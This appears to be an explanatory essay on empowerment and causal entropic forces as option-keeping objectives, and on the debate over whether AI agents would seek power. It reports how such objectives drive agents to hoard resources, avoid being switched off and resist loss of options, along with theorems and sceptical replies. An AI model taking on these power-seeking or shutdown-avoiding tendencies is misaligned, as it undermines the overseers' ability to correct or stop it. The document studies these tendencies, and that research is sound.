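# Empowerment, causal entropic forces and option-keeping objectives as sources of power-seeking

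## What keeping options open means, and what is in dispute

An option-keeping objective scores a situation by how many futures an agent could reach from it, or by how varied those futures are, whatever they contain. The two best known are empowerment and causal path entropy. Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's possible actions could affect what it later observes. Causal path entropy measures how diverse a system's possible paths are from its present state over a fixed time. Neither refers to any particular outcome, so a program that maximises one of them has no task in the usual sense and only selects actions that keep many futures open.

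AI safety researchers care about these objectives because keeping options open looks much like seeking power. Power-seeking means choosing actions that increase one's ability to bring about many different outcomes, whether or not that is the reason for choosing them. Money, tools and continued existence all increase this ability, and a machine that kept acquiring resources might end up taking them from people. *The Causes of Power-seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, opens with the questions of where such behaviour comes from, when it occurs and how strong it is. It may require an option-keeping objective, either explicit or hidden inside another objective. Almost any goal may be enough to produce it, or a goal on its own may produce nothing very alarming.

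### Agents, rewards and horizons

Most of the formal work uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. A state is the situation at one moment, an action is something the agent can do in that state, and a policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent tries to maximize the total it collects over time.

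An agent at a junction can go left into a closet, which locks behind it for good, or right into a hall, from which it cannot return to the junction. In the hall it can wait as long as it likes or enter one of three rooms, each of which also locks for good. The agent could therefore spend the rest of time in any of five places (the closet, the hall or one of the three rooms), and four of them are to the right. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar fork, with a small cluster of states on the left, a slightly richer one on the right, and an exit to shutdown. In the paper's terms, the closet is a terminal state, meaning that every action leaves the agent where it is.

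Agents in this literature usually count later rewards for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward according to how long the agent must wait for it:

total = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here R(s₀) is the reward in the starting state, R(s₁) the reward one step later, and so on. A smaller γ puts more weight on immediate rewards, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. Suppose the closet gives a reward of 1 per step, room 2 gives 1.2 per step, and everywhere else gives none. The agent reaches the closet after one step and room 2 after two, so going left is worth γ/(1−γ) and going right is worth 1.2γ²/(1−γ). Changing γ alone can therefore change whether the agent passes through the hall. With γ at 0.9, left is worth 9 and right is worth 9.72, so the agent goes right, through the hall. With γ at 0.5, the values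 are 1 and 0.6, so it goes left.

The horizon is how far into the future an agent plans or a measure extends, and it affects what counts as an option. After one step from the junction, the agent could be in two places, the closet or the hall. After two steps, it could be in five.

In information theory, the entropy of an uncertain outcome, measured in bits, is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility. If n outcomes are equally likely, this reduces to log₂ n. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time has about 0.88, and a certainty has 0. An agent in the hall that picks a room evenly at random has an entropy of 1.58 bits over rooms. If it picks room 2 ninety-eight times in a hundred and each of the others once, its entropy falls to about 0.16, although all three doors are still open. An entropy bonus, a common ingredient in training, rewards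 the spread of the agent's actual choices, whereas empowerment concerns the range of what its actions could achieve.

For the building, a crude option-keeping score will do: the logarithm of the number of places where the agent could be one step later.

| Place | Moves available | Places one step later | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | left, right | 2 | 1 |
| Closet | none | 1 | 0 |
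| Hall | wait, room 1, room 2, room 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Any of the three rooms | none | 1 | 0 |

An agent that maximises this score at each step goes right and then waits. Entering a room would lower its score from 2 bits to 0, so it stays in the hall forever and never uses the options it has kept.

### Wanting the hall and passing through it

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes final goals as the ends an agent values for their own sakes. Instrumental goals are those it pursues because they help with something else. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals share some of their instrumental ones. Tarsney lists the usual candidates as preserving oneself, protecting one's final goals from tampering, gaining resources and information, improving one's cognition, and keeping one's options open. He thinks many if not all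 of these are forms of power-seeking. For example, an agent must survive to have any power, and wealth gives it more.

Suppose two agents are in the building. The option-keeping agent's final goal is, roughly, to be in the hall. The other agent wants only to be in room 2 and goes through the hall to get there. Both turn right at the junction, so an observer can't tell them apart by their first move. On the second move, the option-keeping agent waits in the hall, while the other enters room 2 and lets the door lock. Many arguments about whether a system "wants power" rely only on evidence like the first move.

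### Robust steering

Reaching a target reliably is different from keeping options open. *The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an "optimizing system" as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even when disturbed along the way. This behaviour can also be called robust steering.

A ball in a bowl (a valley in Flint's version) qualifies. The target is the ball at rest at the bottom, and the basin is every position inside the bowl. A ball flicked sideways still ends up at the bottom, but this robustness has limits. A cube would not roll down, and a ball placed outside the rim would roll somewhere else or stay where it is.

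A house with a thermostat and a furnace works the same way. The target is any temperature between 19 and 21 degrees. If someone opens a window in January, the temperature drops and the furnace brings it back into that range. The basin is the set of temperatures from which the furnace can bring the house back, so a cold spell that overwhelms the furnace pushes the house out of the basin.

Many systems fail the test. Nudging one of several moving billiard balls changes where they all come to rest, so they have no target to return to. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but a molecule that gets out has no tendency to go back in. Flint treats robustness as a matter of degree among the systems that pass. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley lets the system cope with a barrier across the slope, because the robot lifts the ball over it. The robot also adds new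 weaknesses, since one flipped bit in the wrong memory cell could disable it or make it carry the ball uphill.

This definition does not involve options or resources. A tree, another of Flint's examples, gathers water and nutrients as it grows, but the definition does not require this, and the ball gathers nothing. Nor does a system have to obtain its own energy. Every real system eventually runs down, so one of the refinements Flint offers is to assume an external power source for whatever system is under study, which lets a thermostat meet the definition without finding its own fuel.

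An agent can steer robustly toward a state that leaves it with no options. Suppose its fixed target is to be in the closet, and the passage leading there from the junction is several paces long. If the agent is dragged back to the junction ten times, it sets off left ten times. That is robust steering, with the closet as the target and the junction and passage as the rest of the basin. Once the agent succeeds, it is behind a locked door with 0 bits of options. The same can happen in Turner and colleagues' formalism. They consider reward functions that give a reward of 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else, and if that state is a dead end, the best policy is to go there and stay. Their measure of power, POWER, is how well an agent could do from a state on average over a range of reward functions. When the only reward function in the range is one that rewards being in the dead end, the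 dead end has the highest POWER of any state.

So robust steering does not logically require keeping options open. It is harder to say how typical the closet is of real goals, and whether steering against much rougher disturbances would change this conclusion.

### Written in, implied or absent

A system can have an option-keeping objective in more than one way, or have none at all. Designers write one in when their formula itself scores states by the futures reachable from them. The agent that stands forever in the hall has this kind of objective.

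An objective that doesn't mention options can also lead an agent to keep them open. Suppose the designers reward the agent only for finding a prize. The prize is equally likely to be in the closet or in any of the three rooms, and the agent learns which only after it has left the junction. Going right gives it a 3 in 4 chance of the prize, and going left gives it 1 in 4, so the agent ranks the two doors by how many places lie behind each. This ranking depends on the agent's beliefs. If the prize is in the closet nine times in ten, left becomes the better choice by 0.9 to 0.1. Unlike the agent whose written objective is to keep options open, this agent gives up its other options once it knows where the prize is.

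In the remaining case, the agent has no option-keeping objective. This covers the agent that heads for the closet and the agent that wants room 2 and knows where it is. The second agent moves from a place with 1 bit of options to a place with 2, but only because room 2 is on that side. If rooms 1 and 3 were bricked up, this agent would lose nothing it wants, whereas for the option-keeper the value of the hall would fall from 2 bits to 1, giving it a reason to prevent the work.

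The room 2 agent seeks power on the wider half of the definition, because it acts in a way that increases its options. Turner and colleagues use a similar standard, under which one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER, regardless of motive. Readers who think power-seeking requires wanting power will find this too broad. Some of the dispute, though by no means all of it, is about which definition to use.

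### Three positions

On the drive view, keeping options open is a final goal or a built-in tendency of intelligent agents, and it leads them to seek power. Such an agent would head for the hall even if no place in the building gave any reward.

The any-goal view is that power is a useful means to almost any final goal, so an agent can seek power without having an option-keeping objective. Turner and colleagues prove a version of this for ideal agents in environments with certain symmetries. In these environments, most reward functions favour choices that leave more options open, though there are exceptions, such as a reward function for staying in a closet.

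Sceptics hold that serious power-seeking does not follow from having a goal, or even from steering robustly towards it, without a further assumption about what the agent wants. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent may value options, and sometimes pursue them, without going so far as to permanently disempower humanity.

Tarsney takes a position between the any-goal and sceptical views. He sees some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but doubts that it predicts much, because without knowing an agent's final goals one often cannot say which of its choices brings more power. He thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. He also points out that the sceptics Thorstad and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow mainly criticise the arguments for convergent power-seeking,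 and do not claim to have a full argument against it. The two camps are also partly addressing different questions. Turner and colleagues' theorems apply even to a step from the junction to the hall, while Thorstad wants an argument that power-seeking would lead to catastrophe.

The positions part on four points: robustness, uncertainty about goals, power over people, and the behaviour of trained systems.

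The closet-seeker is robust to being pushed back to the junction but not to a jammed door. An agent that had to reach the closet despite jammed doors and people determined to keep it out might do better with tools, allies and a second route. The disagreement is over whether robust steering in general requires such reserves, and how large they would have to be.

It matters whether uncertainty about goals belongs to the agent or to an outside observer. The prize-hunter does not know where the prize is. When Tarsney imagines an agent with randomly generated goals, the randomness represents an observer's ignorance of what the agent wants, and the agent may know its goals perfectly well. A defender of the drive view might suspect that averaging over many goals covertly introduces an option-keeping objective. Turner and colleagues anticipate this objection and say that their results do not depend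 on such uncertainty, since they also apply when the reward function is known.

An agent that keeps its options open in the empty building takes nothing from anybody, but Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when, or whether, POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering humans might even close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. It is also unclear which measure captures the power that people could lose, since *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) shows that a person's empowerment and their ability to attain their goals can diverge.

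The behaviour of trained systems matters because the theorems concern optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues concede that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. Designers also choose rewards with some care instead of drawing them at random. If a trained system gathered resources its task could not conceivably use, that would be evidence for the drive view. If it gathered only what the task could use, the any-goal view would be enough to explain this. If it left useful resources alone when taking them would hurt someone, that would give the sceptics some support.

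## Empowerment: how it is defined and what it makes agents do

The crude score for the building, the logarithm of the number of places one step away, is a special case of empowerment. Designers of adaptive systems normally write a new utility function, which ranks situations from better to worse, for every task. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted one function that would work for any agent, so they introduced empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005).

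They started from familiar cases of striving for power. Animals seek dominance, people and states pursue money and control, and Othello players do well to seek mobility, the number of moves open to them. They argued that all of these strive towards situations in which one could do many different things if one wanted to, so someone who doesn't know what to do should choose the actions that bring status, power, money and control. This advice holds only when all else is equal, and an agent that knows it wants to be in room 2 can use that goal as a better guide.

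Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv added a biological reason in *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year. One wrong action can kill an animal, and evolution corrects such mistakes only through deaths, so animals would benefit from a signal of how good their situation is while they are still alive. The sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank and a person's bank balance are all such signals, but each suits only one sort of creature, so Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as a common measure. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, still treat it as a hypothesis that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, and do not regard the evidence as conclusive.

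### From counting places to measuring influence

Counting places works only when every action has one certain result. To cover other cases, Klyubin and colleagues borrowed from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a channel carries signals from a sender to a receiver, sometimes with errors. Mutual information is the average number of bits that the received signal carries about the signal sent. It depends on the channel and on how often the sender uses each signal. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information the sender can achieve by changing how often it uses each signal. In empowerment, the agent's actions are the signals sent, and its own later sensor readings are the signals received.

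The n-step empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′) = max over p(a) of [H(S′) − H(S′|A)]

A is a sequence of n actions starting from s, S′ is what the agent's sensors register afterwards, and p(a) is the probability that the agent uses each sequence. The entropy H(S′) measures how varied the outcomes are. H(S′|A) measures noise, which is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the actions are known. Empowerment is the largest value of H(S′) − H(S′|A) that any choice of p(a) can give.

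In the hall, each of the agent's four moves reliably leads to a different result. If the agent uses them equally often, H(S′) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits and the noise term is 0, so one-step empowerment is 2 bits. In the closet, every action has the same result, so both terms are 0 and empowerment is 0.

Now suppose the hall floor is so slippery that half the agent's moves fail, and a failed move leaves it in one of the four places at random. The outcomes are as varied as before, so H(S′) is still 2 bits. But the agent ends up where it intended only 62.5% of the time, which makes the noise term about 1.55 bits and reduces empowerment from 2 bits to 0.45. If every move failed, empowerment would be 0. Empowerment is zero wherever the agent has no control over the outcomes, however varied they are, because it subtracts the noise term, which causal path entropy does not do.

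The probabilities must also describe what the agent's actions cause. An agent that opens an umbrella whenever it rains will observe open umbrellas and wet streets together, even though opening the umbrella doesn't make the street wet. Salge and colleagues therefore calculate the outcomes as if the agent set its actions independently of what it had sensed beforehand.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) shows why the formula takes a maximum. It describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent used all 100 equally often, it would nearly always end up in the first state, and the mutual information would be only about 0.056 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The capacity is about 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit, which the agent reaches by using the last action half the time and dividing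 the other half among the rest. The maximum therefore reflects the two outcomes the agent can choose between, however many redundant actions it has.

For noisy worlds, researchers usually find the best proportions with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts by giving every action equal weight. For each action, it computes how much the action's outcomes differ from the average outcome and multiplies the action's weight by the exponential of that difference. It then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. In the 100-action case, the odd action starts with a weight of 0.01 and a difference of ln 100, so its new weight is 0.01 × 100 = 1. The new weights of the other 99 actions also add up to 1. Rescaling gives one half to the odd action and one half to the other 99 together, which is already the right answer, though noisier cases take more rounds.

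The maximum matters more over long horizons. In another of Jung and colleagues' examples, one of three states is a trap with no way out, and in a neighbouring state the agent has two actions with different results. Using every action sequence equally often gives the equivalent of 2 distinct outcomes after one step but only 1.14 after five, because a large share of the 32 possible sequences end in the trap, while the capacity stays at 2. So empowerment does not fall just because most of the agent's options would be disastrous, provided the agent can still choose reliably.

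### Influence that stays unused

Empowerment measures what an agent could do from a state, regardless of what it actually does there. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the empty shell. The proportions of moves that achieve the maximum are used only in the calculation. In the hall they are a quarter for each move, and an agent that followed them would soon be behind a locked door.

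An empowerment-maximising agent typically works out which states its next move could lead to, calculates the empowerment of each, and makes the move that leads to the highest. In the building, this agent goes right at the junction and then stays in the hall permanently.

Jung and colleagues compare a state of high empowerment to the middle of the goal, where a goalkeeper stands before a penalty because the shot could go either way. The comparison works until the kick, when the goalkeeper dives to one side to save the shot. An agent whose only objective is empowerment has no further aim that would give it a reason to commit to one option in this way.

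Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, placed agents in a small three-dimensional block world inspired by Minecraft. On each turn an agent could move, pick up or place a block of earth, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. To score a state, the researchers tried 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions from it and took the logarithm of the number of different locations where the agent ended up.

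One agent could not climb, so if it dug down it could not get back up, and its score would drop. After 1,000 turns it had usually stayed where it was. Its score still counted the underground locations it could reach by digging, although its policy would never take it beyond the nine squares of the surface. Salge and colleagues mention a variant, "sustainable empowerment", that counts only the states from which an agent could return. By that standard the hall is worth no more than the closet, because all three rooms lock permanently.

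### Boxes, mazes and lava

In the earliest experiments, Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on an infinite square grid, where it could step in four directions or stay put. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, wherever it stands. They then added a box and varied whether the agent could push it and whether the agent could sense the box's position. The table gives the range of five-step empowerment, in bits, over the cells around the box.

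| Box | Agent senses only its own position | Agent also senses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot be moved | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.86 to 5.93 |
| Can be pushed | 5.93 everywhere | 5.93 to 7.79 |

An immovable box is an obstacle that cuts the number of cells the agent can reach to as few as 58. A pushable box is the nearest thing to a resource in these early experiments, but it helps the agent only if the agent can sense it. The agent still reaches only 61 cells, but it can leave the box in different positions along the way, so from the best cell it can bring about some 220 distinguishable arrangements of itself and the box. If it can push the box but not sense it, the scores are the same as if there were no box.

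The same paper includes a 10-by-10 maze in which five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells). High-scoring cells tend to have a short average distance to all the others. Jung and colleagues conclude that a high-scoring cell is roughly the best place for an agent to wait if it doesn't yet know its goal but wants to reach it in few steps.

Jung and colleagues also calculated three-step empowerment in a standard test problem, where a taxi on a 5 by 5 grid carries a passenger between four marked stops and each move has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. Empowerment was generally high in the centre and low in the corners. It also rose near the stop where a passenger was waiting and, once the passenger was on board, near the destination, because picking up and dropping off are extra ways to change the world that work only at those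 stops. Empowerment therefore rose near the taxi's subgoals even though the calculation included no reward for deliveries.

These maps describe only the score, but in the block world agents acted on it. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and used the earth to build staircases to the upper levels. A flying agent, which the earth only obstructed, cleared out the middle of the world and often left the corners standing. Salge and colleagues also calculated how an agent with a different body would score in each finished world, and found that the climber's and the flyer's worlds each suited the agent that made it better than the other agent.

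In another experiment, a stream of lava divided the world, and the climbing agent started on the smaller side. Touching the lava killed the agent, and its commands then had no effect. Within about 50 turns, the agent usually took a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side. It chose one action at a time, and each step of building the bridge happened to lead to a state with a higher score, although an observer would think it had planned the bridge.

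When the lava spread across the ground, the outcome varied between runs because sampling made the scores slightly random. Some agents built an island, others dug tunnels, and one stopped the flow with a dam and a trench.

### Balancing without a task

The best-known results come from control problems, where designers would normally specify the goal. Klyubin and colleagues simulated a cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top. At each step, the controller could push the cart left or right with 10 newtons of force. For each state, they calculated how much the 1,024 possible sequences of ten pushes could influence the pole's final angle. Past a critical tilt, no sequence could change where the pole ended up, so empowerment dropped to zero. A controller that always chose the push with the higher expected empowerment kept the pole up.

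Some states with the pole leaning to one side and swinging back scored up to 0.07 bits more than the upright position, but the controller could not reach them and stay there. A maximiser's behaviour therefore depends on which states it can reach and hold as well as on where the score peaks.

Jung and colleagues tested a harder version, in which a pole hangs from a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the motor must first swing it back and forth. They gave the controller a full model of the physics, five possible torques and a horizon of three steps, and added a little noise to the outcomes. Over a 20-second run, it swung the pole up and held it there in nearly the same way as an optimal controller given that explicit goal. The same method kept a simulated bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting tilts. It also made a two-jointed "acrobot", which resembles a gymnast on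 a bar, swing up into a handstand and balance.

These results are impressive for a score that does not include uprightness, but the designers influenced them more than "no task" suggests. For each experiment, Jung and colleagues searched informally for the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect, and they set the noise by trial and error. The acrobot could not have balanced with its two basic actions alone, so they added a third from a conventional controller designed to hold a handstand.

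They also compared learning speeds on the hanging pole when the agent had to learn the physics. The empowerment agent settled into its final behaviour after 3 episodes of 500 steps. R-MAX, a standard algorithm that maximises an explicit reward, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the state space, and then performed somewhat better. The comparison slightly favours empowerment, because R-MAX also had to learn the reward and explored its grid cell by cell, while the empowerment agent had a smoother model that generalised to nearby states.

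Jung and colleagues point out that all these tasks are about staying "alive". An agent has no options once its bicycle has fallen, so keeping its options open requires keeping the bicycle upright. A pure empowerment maximiser would fail if asked to hold the pole at a slant or to reach an arbitrary cell of a maze.

### Horizon, sensors and shortcuts

With a one-step horizon, an agent in a small room scores the same as one in an open field, provided no wall is directly next to the agent in the room. A longer horizon can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the agent in the building could wait at the junction. In one step, it could reach three places from the junction (1.58 bits) and four from the hall (2 bits), so it would still move to the hall. In two steps, it could reach all six places from the junction (2.58 bits) but only the same four from the hall, so it would never leave the junction.

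Very long horizons can make the score useless. In the 10 by 10 maze, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead can reach every cell from every other, so every cell scores log₂ 100 (6.64 bits) and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings who can do everything find no situation better than any other. It happens only where every move can be undone, so the closet still scores 0 at any horizon.

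*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem at 32 steps in its own grid world. Its solution, discounted empowerment, adds up the scores for all horizons and gives longer ones less weight. This preserves the differences visible at short horizons and avoids having to choose a single horizon.

Empowerment counts only the influence that an agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a patient who can make a particular neuron fire. A neurosurgeon may notice the firing, but it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives any result. An agent can therefore raise its empowerment either by moving to a better place or by changing its own sensors and actuators. Klyubin and colleagues tried the second approach with an evolutionary algorithm that selected sensor layouts for high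 empowerment. They later found that close to a signal source the best sensors formed a blob that roughly located the source, while from 12 cells away they formed an arc that gave only its direction.

An agent also benefits from knowing its present situation. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* (2025) explains that *context-free* empowerment lumps all situations together, so an agent needs the context-dependent version to choose between them. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent on an endless grid with four moves. It has 2 bits of one-step empowerment if it knows where it is, but none if it has no idea, because it then cannot predict what coordinates any move will produce. An empowerment maximiser therefore has a reason to value information even before it has a use for that information.

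Researchers nearly always approximate empowerment. Twelve actions over 15 steps give about 15 quadrillion possible sequences, and the block-world agents tried 1,000 of them per state. If one random sequence in a thousand leads to some location, a sample of that size misses the location more than a third of the time. The estimate therefore favours options that an agent can reach by many routes. Salge and colleagues consider this an advantage because such options are harder to lose.

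Another difficulty is that in a continuous world without noise, every tiny difference in an action produces a different outcome, so the capacity can be infinite. Researchers add noise to prevent this, but too little noise makes all actions look distinct and too much makes them all look alike.

### Adding a reward

Few designers want a machine that only waits in the hall. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, give ordinary reward a weight α and empowerment a weight β, and train the agent to maximise the discounted sum of

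αR(s, a) + β log [p(a|s′, s) / π(a|s)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and p(a|s′, s) is the probability an observer would assign to that action after seeing the next state, s′. The ratio is large when the observer can tell from the next state which action the agent took. If the agent in the hall uses its four moves equally often, the ratio is 1 divided by ¼, or 4, and its logarithm is 2 bits.

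An agent that always waits gets nothing from this term, because its action was certain beforehand and the ratio is 1. In this version, the agent is rewarded for its influence only when it uses it. Leibfried and colleagues also try a second version, in which the agent first learns how much empowerment each state offers and then receives that amount as a bonus for being there. This bonus can make the agent wait again. Suppose the bonus equals one-step empowerment in bits, α is 1, and room 2 gives a reward of 1.2 per step. The hall then gives 2β per step, so the agent never enters room 2 if β is above 0.6.

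If p in the formula is replaced by a constant, the extra term becomes an entropy bonus. In a closet full of buttons that do nothing, an agent that pressed them at random would earn the entropy bonus but no empowerment.

Leibfried and colleagues tested both versions on simulated robots against three standard learning algorithms. Both learned faster at the start on three pendulum tasks. The first version also learned faster early on with a four-legged robot, and the second did so with a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. Final results were mixed. The first version beat two of the standard algorithms on every task but one, though it did not consistently beat the strongest, and the second version's bonus did not always help. They attribute this to rewards that sometimes favour states with few options, which puts the reward and empowerment terms in conflict. One remedy they suggest for future work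 is to change the balance between the terms during training.

Schneider and colleagues separate the two stages completely. They calculate the empowerment of every state in a grid world, train a policy with that as its only reward, and then retrain the policy to reach a particular goal. Policies that had first learned to maximise empowerment over long horizons adapted to the new task with less data. This fits the maze results, since an agent that already heads for central places has less distance to cover to most goals. An option-keeping objective can therefore shape a system and then be removed from its reward. The speed of learning does not show how much of the option-keeping behaviour remains after retraining.

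### Survival, confinement and resources

An agent that maximises empowerment seeks power even on the narrow definition, since it chooses actions because they increase its options. It avoids death because of how designers model death. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating an agent that a predator has eaten as one whose actions all have the same effect, which makes its empowerment zero. Being switched off or locked in a closet would count in the same way if the agent's model included it. The agent avoids such outcomes without an added penalty, but only when it can foresee them within its horizon, so a slow threat doesn't affect its choices until the threat is close enough.

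How agents treat resources is less straightforward. Three agents had the same objective, but the climber made earth into stairs, the flying agent destroyed it, and the agent that couldn't climb left it alone. An agent's body determines what it can do with a resource, and those uses add to its empowerment only if its sensors can detect the effects.

If an agent has 100 coins, can give away any number of them in one step, and senses only how many it has left, it can reach 101 different balances, which gives it 6.66 bits of empowerment. With 200 coins it would have 7.65 bits. Such an agent would hoard coins, always collecting and never spending them. If it sensed only its location, it would ignore coins unless they could pay for a journey within its horizon.

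Empowerment grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so each doubling adds only one bit. An agent can still gain from more coins, but if it also has an ordinary reward, each further coin influences it less as the pile grows. The agent's sensors also limit its empowerment. If they have only eight possible readings, empowerment cannot exceed 3 bits, and an agent that has reached 3 bits gains nothing by acquiring more, though it would still have a reason to stop anyone from taking away what keeps it there.

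## Causal entropic forces and the objection that the force is zero

Causal path entropy, unlike empowerment, also counts variety that the agent cannot control. In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) proposed it as a link between physics and intelligence, and reported that a force pushing simple objects towards higher path entropy made them balance a pole, use a tool and cooperate. Kappen (2013) later argued in *Comment* that this force is exactly zero for the systems they describe.

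### From states to paths

The idea extends an ordinary entropic force, such as the pull of a stretched rubber band. The band's molecules have many more crumpled arrangements than straight ones, so random thermal motion tends to crumple them and shorten the band. Physicists write this force as F = T∇S, where T is temperature, S is entropy, and ∇S points in the direction in which entropy rises fastest.

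Wissner-Gross and Freer replace arrangements with paths. A path is everything a system does over a fixed time τ, the horizon, and they group together all the paths that start from the same present state x(0). The causal path entropy of that state is

S_c = −k_B ∫ Pr(path | x(0)) ln Pr(path | x(0)) d(path)

This is the formula for the entropy of a coin, with an integral in place of the sum because paths form a continuum. Boltzmann's constant, k_B, converts the result into physical units. Pr is the probability that the system follows a given path, allowing for everything its surroundings might do in the meantime. The causal entropic force is then

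F = T_c ∇S_c

The "causal path temperature" T_c sets how strongly the force pushes the system towards states with higher path entropy. The only other free parameter is the horizon τ. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, says the main relations had appeared in his simpler model a decade earlier.

Wissner-Gross and Freer list three limits in which the force vanishes. The first is when the dynamics are the same everywhere, as on an endless empty plain, because every starting point then has equally varied paths. The second is when the horizon shrinks to zero, because the paths then have no time to diverge. The third is when the system and its surroundings are deterministic, because each state then has only one path. Empowerment can still be positive in the third case, as it is in the hall, because it depends on what the agent could do, whereas path entropy depends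 on what the system is likely to do.

Path entropy therefore needs a source of randomness. Wissner-Gross and Freer use a heat bath, which pushes the parts of the system on which the causal force acts. At short regular intervals, the bath applies a random push drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The typical size of the push depends on the object's mass, the bath's temperature T_r and the length of the interval. It does not depend on the object's position, and Kappen's objection relies on this fact.

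From these assumptions they derive a working formula for the force:

F = −(2T_c/T_r) ∫ f(0) Pr(path | x(0)) ln Pr(path | x(0)) d(path)

Here f(0) is the first random push on each path. The formula averages these first pushes, giving more weight to those that lead to more diverse paths.

### Four simulations

In the first simulation, the force acted on a particle along both axes of a two-dimensional box and pushed it to the centre. The centre is farthest from the walls, so Wissner-Gross and Freer reason that it leaves the most varied paths open. Ordinary diffusion would also move the particle's average position towards the centre over time, but its most likely position would stay where it started.

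In the second, the force acted only on a cart with a pole hanging from it. The cart swung the pole up and kept it upright. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that the cart can easily swing an upright pole to any other angle. A constantly spinning pole would also pass through every angle, but always in the same direction, which would limit the variety of its angular momentum.

The third simulation was based on tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows. Three disks stood for an animal, a tool and an object of interest, and the force acted only on the animal disk. The object was stuck in a tube too narrow for the animal disk to enter. The animal disk hit the smaller tool disk, which went into the tube and knocked the object loose. The animal disk could then push the object around. The measure counts the paths of all three disks, including the two the force does not act on, so freeing a stuck disk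 should raise the measure.

The fourth had two animal disks in separate compartments, each driven by an independent force. Each compartment contained a handle, and the string between the handles wound around a movable bar that carried a target disk. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and drag so that pulling both ends of the string at once worked much better than pulling one. They also started the animal disks in uneven positions, so success required coordinated timing. The animal disks lined up, pushed both handles down together and brought the target within reach.

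This kind of behaviour appeared in all four systems when two conditions held. First, the energy of the forcing, k_B T_c, was larger than the typical energy of the system's own motion, which for the cart is the energy needed to lift the hanging pole. Second, the horizon was longer than the system's typical time scale, which for the cart is the time the pole would take to swing through a half circle under gravity.

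Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that causal entropic forces could be a "potentially universal" model of adaptive behaviour, and Wissner-Gross has drawn conclusions from them about AI taking control. A commenter in *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, an online discussion of the paper, objects that anyone could run such a simulation, see where the disks end up, and only then call them a hand, a tool and a piece of food. This is fair criticism of the two puzzles, because the force does not distinguish food from any other stuck disk. The objection is weaker against the cart and pole, because swinging a pole up and balancing it is difficult whatever one calls it.

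### Why the force should be zero

Kappen's objection concerns the mathematics. He considers any system that moves in small time steps according to

x_{t+1} = x_t + f(x_t) + noise

The function f can be anything, so it can include gravity, hinges and friction. The noise is Gaussian and may affect only some of the variables, as the heat bath does.

The next state depends only on the present one, so the probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, which makes the path entropy a sum of one-step entropies:

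S(x₀) = s(x₀) + E[s(x₁)] + … + E[s(x_{T−1})]

Here s(x) is the uncertainty about the next state when the system is in state x, and E averages over the states the system might have reached by then.

For Gaussian noise, the one-step entropy has a simple form. Once x is known, f(x) is known too, and it only shifts the bell curve to a different place without changing its width. In one dimension, with noise of standard deviation σ, the one-step entropy is

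s = ½ ln(2πeσ²)

If σ is the same everywhere, so is s. With σ equal to 1, each step adds 1.42 nats to the path entropy, so ten steps add 14.2 nats from any starting state. The path entropy has no slope, so the force is zero.

A pole that starts upright has the same path entropy as one that starts at the bottom, even though its final angle is harder to predict. Path entropy measures uncertainty about the whole path. Once the path up to a given step is known, the only new uncertainty at the next step comes from the latest random push, and these pushes are just as varied for a hanging pole as for an upright one.

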